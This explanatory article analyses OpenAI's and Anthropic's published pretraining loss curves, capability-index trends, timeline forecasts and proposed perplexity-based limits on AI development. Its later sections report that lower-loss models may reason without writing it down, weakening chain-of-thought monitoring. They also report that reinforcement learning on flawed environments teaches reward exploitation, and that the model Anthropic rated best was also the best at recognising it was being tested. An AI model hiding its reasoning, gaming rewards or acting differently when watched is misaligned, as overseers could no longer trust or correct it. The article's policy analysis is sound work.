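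The break missing from the capability scores is therefore about a doubling in speed, which is harder to detect than a sevenfold change. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159.0 to 164.9, so individual scores are uncertain by about three points either way. A steady doubling over nine months would still be visible, but a 25% speed-up could easily go unnoticed. The conversion from loss to points is also uncertain, because it comes from two old models that also differed in their post-training.

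### The same loss with very different scores

OpenAI's models also show capability rising without a matching fall in loss. Lorica compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The two had nearly equal losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering.

Epoch AI's September table has a somewhat smaller gap for this pair, and it contains two more pairs of OpenAI models with similar losses.

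| Earlier model | Later model with similar loss | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 126.2 → 153.3 | 27 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | 128.8 → 147.1 | 18 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 137.6 → 158.7 | 21 |

These gains include everything OpenAI learned about post-training between the two releases. Two pairs of open models give a cleaner comparison, because the models in each pair were released close together and share a base model, and so its pretraining loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 less than a month after DeepSeek-V3. R1 scores 139.7 and V3 scores 133.1. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its largest Qwen3 model on the same day. The version that reasons before answering scores 144.8, almost six points more than the one that does not.

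GPT-4.1 shows that better post-training can also raise scores without long reasoning. It came out two months after GPT-4.5, doesn't reason at length, and probably uses GPT-4o's older and weaker base model. Its score of 137.5 is nearly the same as GPT-4.5's, so better post-training had made up for a clearly higher loss.

### Why reasoning leaves the loss unchanged

Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Measuring the loss again afterwards wouldn't capture the benefit of that training either, because the model can't write out its working before predicting each token. So even a reasoning model has to guess a token that is the result of a long calculation.

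Benchmarks and METR's tasks let the model write as much as it needs. Suppose a problem has ten steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves the problem about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). If reinforcement learning teaches it to check its work and repair half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and solves the problem about 78% of the time, with no change to its base model.

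Better pretraining can have the same effect. A stronger base model that gets each step right 97.5% of the time without checking would also solve 78% of such problems. A benchmark that records only the final answer would give the two models the same score, although their losses differ.

### METR's hypothesis

In METR's note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ both in loss and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a task. Better use of these tokens can raise benchmark results even when loss barely changes. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models, and ECI and MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly. The scores could therefore rise steadily while the source of the gains changed.

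In a made-up series of capability scores, each 0.01 fall in loss adds one point, and the rest of the gain comes from better use of output tokens.

| Start of year | Loss | Points from lower loss | Points from better use of tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.92 | | | 130 |
| 2025 | 0.90 | 2 | 12 | 144 |
| 2026 | 0.88 | 2 | 12 | 158 |
| 2027 | 0.78 | 10 | 4 | 172 |

The score rises by 14 points every year. Loss falls five times as fast in the last year as before, but the total gain stays the same because the gain from using tokens better drops from 12 points to 4.

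METR asks readers to treat such explanations with caution. On its *Notes* page, it describes the series as "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation", and Techkoll reports that notes get less review than METR's main research and don't necessarily represent the organisation's view.

The hypothesis requires one kind of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up, and by a similar amount. That could be a coincidence, but OpenAI's choices could also have caused it. Pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for the same chips and researchers. If OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025 mainly on reinforcement learning and then moved resources to a series of new base models, progress from reinforcement learning would have slowed as pretraining sped up. A larger base model also costs more to run per token, which gives OpenAI a reason to shorten the model's answers.

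OpenAI's recent models do write less. GPT-6 Astra used the fewest tokens of any agent in the Coding Agent Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's models hold nearly all the best combinations of high scores and low token use. Claude Fable 5.2 is the only model from another company among them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

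This could explain part of the missing gain. Suppose that doubling the number of output tokens adds three points to a model's score. A new base model is six points better than the old one at equal length, but the company trains it to finish in a quarter of the tokens. The two changes cancel out, so the score stays the same but the model is much cheaper to use. GPT-6.2 Sol is a real example of falling costs. It roughly matches GPT-6 Astra, released ten weeks earlier, on Artificial Analysis's main index at about 15% of the cost per task. ECI doesn't measure such savings.

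However, shorter answers may come from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining, because reinforcement learning can also teach a model to stop when it has finished instead of checking the same result five times. If so, OpenAI would have become better at using tokens in 2026, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis requires.

### Scores without long reasoning

A more direct test would limit the models' output so that they can't reason at length. If Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich are right, OpenAI's scores on such a test should have risen slowly until early 2026 and much faster afterwards, when loss also began falling faster.

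Comparing two models that don't reason at length provides limited evidence for METR's explanation. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI designed to answer quickly, has an ECI of 143.6, six points above GPT-4.5's 137.6. The full GPT-5.5 is 21 points ahead of GPT-4.5. If GPT-5.5 Instant uses the same base model as GPT-5.5, its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, and most of the difference in scores disappears when neither model can reason at length, as METR's explanation predicts. But GPT-5.5 Instant may have a smaller base model, and a single pair can't show when the trend changed.

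OpenAI could run the full test by calculating its own version of Epoch AI's index for each of the 13 models on its loss chart, at several fixed limits on output. That version, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index, appears in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). METR has also looked into measures of this kind. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare AI agents as their performance changes with spending.

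### When each company's scores did bend

OpenAI's capability scores have changed pace once before, in 2024, when they began rising twice as fast. nostalgebraist compares this with the doubling of Anthropic's pace in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup also made the industry's best scores accelerate in 2024, because its models then overtook the others and held the lead for a while. The pace of Anthropic's scores did not change that year.

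Epoch AI's table is consistent with the later date for Anthropic. The company's best score rose by about 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The ratio depends on which models one picks, but it is close to nostalgebraist's factor of two.

OpenAI's ECI scores began rising faster in 2024, when its pretraining loss was nearly flat, and kept the same pace in 2026, when loss began falling faster. This supports the view that reinforcement learning drove most of the earlier progress. It also makes a measurement problem in ECI a less likely explanation, since the index did detect a doubling in OpenAI's rate of improvement in 2024 and in Anthropic's a year later.

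nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best scores did not speed up twice and end at four times the original pace. Each company had one doubling, with roughly steady progress before and after it. Large-scale reinforcement learning may produce a lasting but limited increase in speed. If so, OpenAI had used up its increase by 2025, and the lower loss of 2026 would have had to add a new one. That has not clearly happened, and METR's hypothesis would explain why.

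### Equal points may not mean equal progress

The indices' units may also hide a break. ECI is based only on test results, and the distance between two scores depends on the shape Epoch AI assumes for the curves. A scale with its top stretched, and the curves reshaped to match, would fit the same results equally well. If every point above 155 counted double, for example, OpenAI's rate of progress would appear to double at the beginning of 2026.

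METR's time horizon has an uneven scale of this sort. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

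The uneven region that Fithian found is too low on the scale to affect OpenAI's 2026 models, whose horizons are several hours or more. To explain the missing break, a similar problem at the top of the scale would have to begin just when loss started to fall faster. It would also mean that Anthropic's progress in 2026 was even faster than it looks.

A shortage of hard tests is a more ordinary reason why scores might not show a gain. In the earlier example, ten points of ability raised the result on the easier benchmark from 88% to 98%, and another ten would add less than two percentage points. Kinniment and colleagues say in their full title that the capabilities METR studies are "getting harder to measure". As models approach the maximum score on the available tests, large and moderate improvements start to produce similar results.

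The tests also favour certain skills. Epoch AI found that its evidence of acceleration came mainly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Better pretraining might instead have improved knowledge or judgement, though there is little sign so far of a large improvement in judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for an employee. Both tests are demanding, however, so a model could improve considerably and still fail them.

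GPT-6 Astra also did not excel in software engineering, the skill one might expect to benefit most because OpenAI measures loss on code. Lee gives Astra 170 on the mathematical version of ECI, a record at the time, but 164 on the software-engineering version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Post-training probably strongly influences which skills a lower loss improves.

### A gain that arrives later

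The break may not have shown up in the scores yet. GPT-5.5's loss was only about as low as GPT-4.5's, so OpenAI's models did not clearly improve on the company's earlier best loss until later in 2026. Epoch AI's September table ends just before GPT-6 Astra. Most of the scores that make 2026 look ordinary therefore come from models whose pretraining was not exceptional by OpenAI's standards.

Reinforcement learning also has to catch up with each new base model. GPT-4.5 had an unusually low loss in early 2025, but OpenAI never released a reasoning version of it, and o3 outscored it by more than nine points two months later. A better base model succeeds more often in its first attempts, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to strengthen. OpenAI had only a few months to use this advantage for GPT-6.2 Astra.

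The latest top score is about four points above Epoch AI's trend. A delayed gain would look like this at first, but the gap is also well within ordinary scatter, and the score may belong to Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Epoch AI's trend reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. If OpenAI's next models score above that range, the break in capability will have come roughly a year after the break in loss.

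## Has Anthropic's loss also fallen faster?

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki, and METR then updated its post. Techkoll reports that METR sees a faster decline at Anthropic too. METR attributes part of the difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was relatively flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

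### Anthropic's curve

The curve starts with Claude 1 in March 2023 and ends with three unreleased internal models. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic measures loss on its own code, as OpenAI does. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the values below, along with scores on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
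| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
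| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

凤凰网 describes the curve as markedly steeper in 2026. The description of the charts in Kaplan's post mentions only that loss falls over time at both companies. The public models show little sign of a steeper slope after April. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, loss fell by 0.013 in seven months, or 0.022 a year, compared with an average of 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview. (凤凰网 gives September as Fable 5.2's release month in one place, which would raise the recent rate to 0.031 a year.) If the November internal model is included, loss fell by 0.025 in the same seven months, about twice the average rate up to Mythos Preview.

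Several models have equal or nearly equal losses, so some of them probably share a pretraining run. The three Sonnets are the clearest case, and Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also match each other. The internal model from August is within 0.001 of Fable 5.2. If those two share a base model, Anthropic had finished it about three months before Fable 5.2's public release, a delay similar to the one gw infers for GPT-6.2 Astra.

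### How large is the bend?

凤凰网 gives no values for models released between February 2025 and April 2026, and the size of the bend depends heavily on how Anthropic's loss changed in those 14 months. The table below uses three guesses for Anthropic's loss in February 2026, when METR's trend for OpenAI bends. For each guess, it compares the average rate at which loss fell from March 2023 to February 2026 with the rate over the next nine months. These rates are rough calculations from the end points, not a fit like METR's.

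| Assumed loss in February 2026 | Speed-up, counting to Fable 5.2 | Speed-up, counting to the November internal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.279 (no progress after Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4.8 times | 6.2 times |
| 0.265 (some progress) | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.254 (steady decline to Mythos Preview) | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |

METR's remark that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 is evidence against the top row. The middle column is fairer to compare with the factor of seven, because METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit. Together, these suggest that the loss of Anthropic's public models sped up by a factor of between one (no change) and about two and a half.

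Some of that may be a single drop, because Mythos models are Anthropic's largest, and larger models usually have a lower loss. The public models would fit well with a drop when Mythos arrived, after which loss kept falling at roughly the old pace. dprkay found a similar pattern in Anthropic's capability scores.

Model size can't fully explain the lower losses. Opus 5.5 is in a smaller size class than Fable 5.1, which came out a month earlier, but it has a lower loss. Better data or methods probably made up for the smaller size.

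OpenAI's factor of seven is large partly because its loss fell slowly at first. METR's early slope for OpenAI is about 2% a year, while Anthropic's loss fell more steadily, by about 6% a year, from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If OpenAI's loss had also fallen by 6% a year before the bend, or about 0.055 nats, its later slope of 0.156 nats a year would be just under three times as steep instead of seven. Similarly, OpenAI's 2026 pace is 2.7 times its own average since ChatGPT.

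### Why the two companies' values don't compare

Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, and 凤凰网 puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and its own units. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts code three times as well.

Tokenizers are one reason for caution, but they can't account for a gap this large on their own. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers Anthropic's loss per token. To explain the whole gap, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to cut the same code into 3.2 times as many tokens. If OpenAI's tokens average four bytes, Anthropic's would average only about 1.25, or little more than one character each.

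A difference in units could explain much more of the gap between the two companies' losses. Assuming four bytes per token, GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 nats per token is about 0.19 nats per byte, or 0.27 bits per byte. Anthropic's 0.237 falls between these values, so the two companies' losses would be in the same range if Anthropic measures loss per byte.

Converting both curves to the same unit is easy. Davidmanheim reports that three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard. The difference in test text is harder to correct for, because no formula can convert a loss on Anthropic's code into a loss on OpenAI's. One codebase may contain more standard patterns, stricter naming rules or more configuration files, all of which make the next token easier to guess. To compare loss levels, someone would have to run both companies'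 models on the same text.

oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared. Strictly speaking, the slopes don't compare either, since they have units too: 0.022 a year at Anthropic and 0.022 a year at OpenAI are different amounts of progress. The ratio of two slopes within one company's curve has no unit. Suppose Anthropic's test and OpenAI's test are related by

L_A = c·L_O + d

where L_A and L_O are the losses that the same model would get on the two tests, c reflects the difference in units and d a difference in how predictable the texts are. Multiplying every loss by c multiplies both slopes by c, so their ratio stays the same. Adding d shifts the whole curve up or down without changing any slope.

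| Comparison between the companies | Holds if only the units differ | Holds if the texts also differ by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Which company has the lower loss | No | No |
| Percentage fall in loss | Yes | No |
| Date of the bend | Yes | Yes |
| Later slope divided by earlier slope | Yes | Yes |

The calculation above with 6% a year uses percentages, so it is less secure than a comparison of bends.

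Even the ratio of slopes is only approximately comparable, because the relation between losses on two tests may not be a straight line. Loss is harder to reduce near its floor, and Anthropic's loss on its code may be closer to the floor than OpenAI's. If the floor were 0.20 for Anthropic's test and 0.50 for OpenAI's, Anthropic's reducible loss (the part above the floor) would have fallen from 0.050 to 0.037 between April and November 2026, and OpenAI's from about 0.35 to 0.26. Both companies would have removed about a quarter of their reducible loss, although OpenAI's curve looks much steeper. If Anthropic's floor were 0.10 instead, it would have removed only 9%. Nobody has published a floor for either test, so a weaker bend in Anthropic's curve doesn't prove that its pretraining improved less.

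Anthropic's curve could also have measurement errors. If it shows loss per token, a new tokenizer that split code into 12% more tokens would by itself lower the loss from 0.279 to 0.250. OpenAI's tokenizer switch in 2024 would have had the opposite effect.

### What Anthropic's curve suggests about the cause

Anthropic uses different text and different software, so a fault in OpenAI's measuring software or a leak of its held-out code could not make Anthropic's loss appear to fall faster. If both companies' losses have fallen faster, a mistake at OpenAI is less likely to be the whole explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence against a shift towards code in training. Both companies test on code and have good commercial reasons to train on more of it, so both could have improved more on these tests than on ordinary prose.

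The comparison fits gw's catch-up explanation fairly well. gw proposed it before Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which is steadier than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss also plateaued, with the three Sonnets at the same loss for eight months, but OpenAI's plateau lasted almost three years.

OpenAI's speed-up could have a cause shared with Anthropic as well as causes in its own history. Without its flat years, OpenAI's speed-up would be a little under three times, not far from the upper end of the range for Anthropic's public models. A shared cause, such as better synthetic data or AI help with research, could have produced a modest acceleration at both companies, and OpenAI's catch-up could have added to its own. The shared part may be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the catch-up also made OpenAI's later slope steeper.

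Anthropic's loss shows a less clear bend than OpenAI's, which suggests that AI help was not the main cause of OpenAI's bend. METR credits AI with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up, so if AI help were the main cause, one would expect a strong bend at Anthropic too. AI may have helped more with reinforcement learning than with pretraining, but then it would also be a poor explanation for a sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

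OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves seem to have steepened much closer together in time than their capability scores, which nostalgebraist says accelerated about a year apart. That favours a shared cause. But the largest known drop in Anthropic's curve ends with Mythos Preview in April 2026, close to the date of OpenAI's Spud, and competition alone could easily have led both companies to train larger models in the same few months, without any common breakthrough.

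Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, has said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 operations in training, and in many cases far less, according to 凤凰网. Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability over the past few years. These statements make it less likely that enormous training runs caused the decline in Anthropic's loss in 2026. Hardware could still have played a larger role, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could have used ten times as many as its predecessor. McCandlish's statement also covers only most of the models, and the largest could be the exceptions. OpenAI may have relied more on hardware than Anthropic did.

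A third company's curve would help show whether the first two share a cause or reflect each company's own history. Google is the obvious candidate, but it seems not to have published one. On 30 November, in the post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to release their figures. 凤凰网 reports another call, after Kaplan's post, for Google to do the same. Mowshowitz thinks it is fine if the numbers can't be compared between companies at first, because the trend within each family of models matters most.

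Outsiders can already measure the losses of base models with released weights by running every model on the same text and correcting for the tokenizer, as Ivanov did for 19 open models. Plotting these losses by release date, with an adjustment for model size, could show whether open models also began to improve faster in early 2026. If they did, that would suggest a widely available cause, such as better public data or published methods, because the open developers don't share OpenAI's history or Anthropic's internal tools.

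## What do the figures mean for forecasts and proposed limits on AI development?

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses to support a forecast and a proposal. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68–0.70, and he wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor such models. The forecast assumes that loss indicates what a model can do. The time left to agree on limits depends on whether loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate.

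### Which abilities came at which loss

OpenAI's chart labels five of its points with an ability. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) gives the labels together with the exact losses.

| Loss | Model | Date | Ability on OpenAI's chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.986 | GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.913 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
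| 0.871 | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 | February 2026 | Useful programmer |
| 0.828 | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Cybersecurity expert |
| 0.761 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| 0.68–0.70 | None yet | | Unknown |

The last label is Pachocki's best evidence. OpenAI tests its models on unsolved problems in mathematics, and groundbreaking results began soon after it switched to a model at about 0.76. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) retells his account of solutions to long-open problems appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in pretraining research, and overfeed.news quotes him on an "avalanche" of fundamental advances "as soon as 2027". He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

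Other points on the chart fit less well. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, almost the same as GPT-5.3 Codex a year later. OpenAI calls only GPT-5.3 Codex a useful programmer, so a year of better post-training probably made most of the difference. (Mowshowitz's reading of the chart paired GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5's loss of 0.848 is further away.) The label on GPT-4 has a similar delay. OpenAI didn't release o1, its first model trained to think at length before answering, until September 2024, and o1's loss was 0.904.

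A lower loss seems to make an ability possible, while post-training determines when it appears. This is close to Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities already latent in the base model. But it makes the chart harder to use for prediction, because the label describes the whole model, while the loss measures only the base model.

The window of 0.68–0.70 comes from extrapolating recent progress. The five labelled losses are 0.056 apart on average, so another step of that size would bring the loss to about 0.705. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities to expect at that level and that developers may not be testing for them today.

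### When would loss reach the window?

The table below gives the time needed to reach 0.70 and then 0.68 at three constant rates, starting from GPT-6.2 Astra and from OpenAI's unreleased model, which had already reached 0.732 in November.

| Rate | Fall per year | From 0.761 | From 0.732 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's later slope | 0.156 | 5 to 6 months | 2.5 to 4 months |
| Average since ChatGPT | 0.058 | 13 to 17 months | 7 to 11 months |
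| METR's early slope | 0.022 | 3 to 4 years | 1.5 to 2.5 years |

At the fast slope, OpenAI would release a model in the window in April or May 2027, and at the slow one in 2029 or 2030. The right-hand column matters more for safety inside the company, because staff use new models before customers do. One new base model could reach the window, because its upper edge is 0.032 below 0.732, and loss fell by 0.045 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out two months apart.

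The unreleased model also fits the fast slope fairly well. OpenAI announced on 8 September that an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If the label at 0.761 refers to that result, OpenAI had a model with roughly that loss about ten weeks before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. A fall from 0.761 to 0.732 by mid-November would be a rate of about 0.15 a year.

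None of these dates is a forecast, because the rate may change again. For the loss to keep falling in a straight line, effective compute would have to grow by ever larger increases. Under the scaling assumptions used earlier, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes 5 to 21 times as much effective compute, and lowering it to 0.68 takes 9 to 90 times as much. If effective compute kept growing as fast as it did in 2026, OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about five to eight months and 0.68 in about seven to eleven. That is somewhat later than the straight line implies, but still in 2027.

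日本時事新聞 reports that Pachocki, in a footnote, attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only part of it to automation. Gains that took years to build up may not come again at the same rate, as gw's catch-up explanation also implies. But if AI systems produce the burst of pretraining research that Pachocki considers possible for 2027, loss could fall even faster than METR found it has since early 2026.

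Even a correct forecast of when loss will reach 0.70 would not be enough to predict when any particular ability will appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in a reply quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI added the ability labels to the chart afterwards. Someone who had known in 2023 that loss would reach 0.76 in 2026 could not have inferred from that figure that the model would solve famous problems in mathematics.

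Uncertainty about what a model with a loss of 0.69 can do can support either side of the argument over limits. Without knowing that, nobody can show that 0.69 is the right place to stop. But tests for specific abilities only work for abilities someone thought of beforehand, and loss gives some warning of others.

### Pachocki's common limits

The proposal has two parts. First, developers should agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 window by the time anyone first uses one. The agreement would cover how much they disclose and how to "red-team" the models' safety cases, which means looking for holes in a company's argument that its model is safe. Second, developers should set common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay behind each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The first limit would lead to further ones.

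His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, people or other AI systems read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and look for signs of bad intentions. This works only if the model needs to write down the reasoning that matters. OpenAI reported on 10 November that models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing that reasoning down, and it expects such monitoring to become harder.

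In the proposal, loss therefore serves as a rough guide to ability and may also indicate how much hidden reasoning a model can do. If two models had equal benchmark scores, the one with the lower loss would probably be harder to monitor because it might do more hidden reasoning.

Pachocki does not set a value for the first limit. 日本時事新聞 notes that he also does not say who would check the measurements or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Three of his colleagues answered early criticism by saying OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal yet, according to Davidmanheim.

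### The case for using loss

Sam Altman said that agreeing on common limits would be "very wise" and would help ensure safety and control. He linked the idea to an accord at the White House in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Mowshowitz considers perplexity highly useful, although it does not reflect post-training and is hard to compare across companies.

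None of the three argues that loss is enough by itself. Their case for it looks better when loss is compared with training compute, the measure lawmakers use now. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main safety duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that better algorithms have made training compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10^25, but a lower threshold would have the same problem as methods improve. Tenobrus, the METR staff member, also prefers loss to compute but isn't sure it is the right measure for slowing development.

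Loss is also available earlier than benchmark scores for the trained model. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts, and scaling laws let them estimate it before a large run ends. A company could therefore see that a planned model would cross a limit and change the plan before the model is finished.

Kaplan accepts much of this. He writes that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and that he is eager to work on shared measures. But he objects to using loss as the basis for a limit, and gives three reasons.

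### A limit that does not cover reinforcement learning

Kaplan first objects that a limit on pretraining loss would stop the wrong models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

If developers had agreed on a limit of 0.88 at the beginning of 2025, OpenAI could not have released GPT-4.5, but it could still have released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The limit would not have affected the company's main line of models until February 2026, and by then its best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen to 155.

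*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already pointed out that governments were basing their AI laws on the growth of pretraining just as companies turned to reasoning models. The proposed limit on loss would fix the problem of using compute as a measure, but it would still apply only to the first stage of training.

Ivanov estimates that ECI scores rose 52% as fast among open reasoning models with the same loss as among the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that ratio held under a cap, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies, especially once post-training is the only way left to improve.

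A cap might have achieved less at OpenAI. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, loss fell by 0.025 and ECI rose by 27 points. By the rough conversion from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the lower loss accounts for only three or four of those points. If so, a cap at GPT-4's level would have prevented about a seventh of the gain. Those years were unusual, however, because reasoning models arrived, and the next gains from reinforcement learning may be smaller.

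Supporters can partly answer by pointing out that Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so he never proposed to limit loss alone. Halving the speed of progress would also help a lot if the purpose is to gain time for research on monitoring. But the first objection shows that the "other measurements" would have to cover about half of the progress, and Pachocki has said little about them.

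### A number that is cheap to make worse

The second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Companies normally want their scores to look good, but under a limit on loss they would benefit from scores that look worse.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan lists several ways to raise the loss without harming the final model:

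- Developers usually shrink the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could do less of this.
- They could add a second training goal, or use text diffusion, which trains a model to repair a whole passage over several passes instead of predicting one token after another.
- They could let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data.

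None of these requires an intention to cheat. A company choosing between two roughly equal methods would have a reason to prefer the one with the higher loss. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so the choice would cost the company almost nothing. Lowering a capability score is harder, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results, and auditors would be more likely to notice.

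A small distortion in the measured loss would be enough to delay when a company reaches a limit. Adding 0.02, slightly less than the 0.022 difference in loss between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, would give the company almost seven more weeks at METR's fast slope and eleven more months at the slow slope.

Opinions differ on how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could do so on purpose, but thinks a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most alternatives. Inspectors with access to the base model could make it harder still by taking a copy, finishing its training with a standard procedure and testing it on text of their own choosing. That would undo the first trick on Kaplan's list and probably the third, but a model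 trained for a different goal might have no comparable loss.

Text chosen by the inspectors would also make it easier to compare companies, which now measure loss on separate private tests.

### More reinforcement learning, and why that could be worse

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap could make AI more dangerous. If companies could not improve their base models, they would use far more reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper ones. They might even move some ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the cap would not apply.

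He considers reinforcement learning the riskier stage because it strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If an environment's scoring is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to chase scores more generally. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence from Anthropic that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

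Pretraining, by contrast, only trains a model to predict text, and Kaplan argues that stronger base models learn more from alignment training. Anthropic gave four models the same post-training, then used an automated audit to score how often each one misbehaved, so lower scores are better.

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
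| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve with every step up in size, but there are only four scores. Kaplan points out that Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, which may partly explain why it behaved better. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial and says there is no reliable science of alignment yet.

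The comparison is also only an indirect test of the objection, because it varies the base model and keeps the post-training similar. The objection to a cap depends on whether a small base model with a lot of reinforcement learning behaves worse than an equally capable large one with less. Anthropic could train such a pair, which would provide much better evidence about whether a cap is dangerous.

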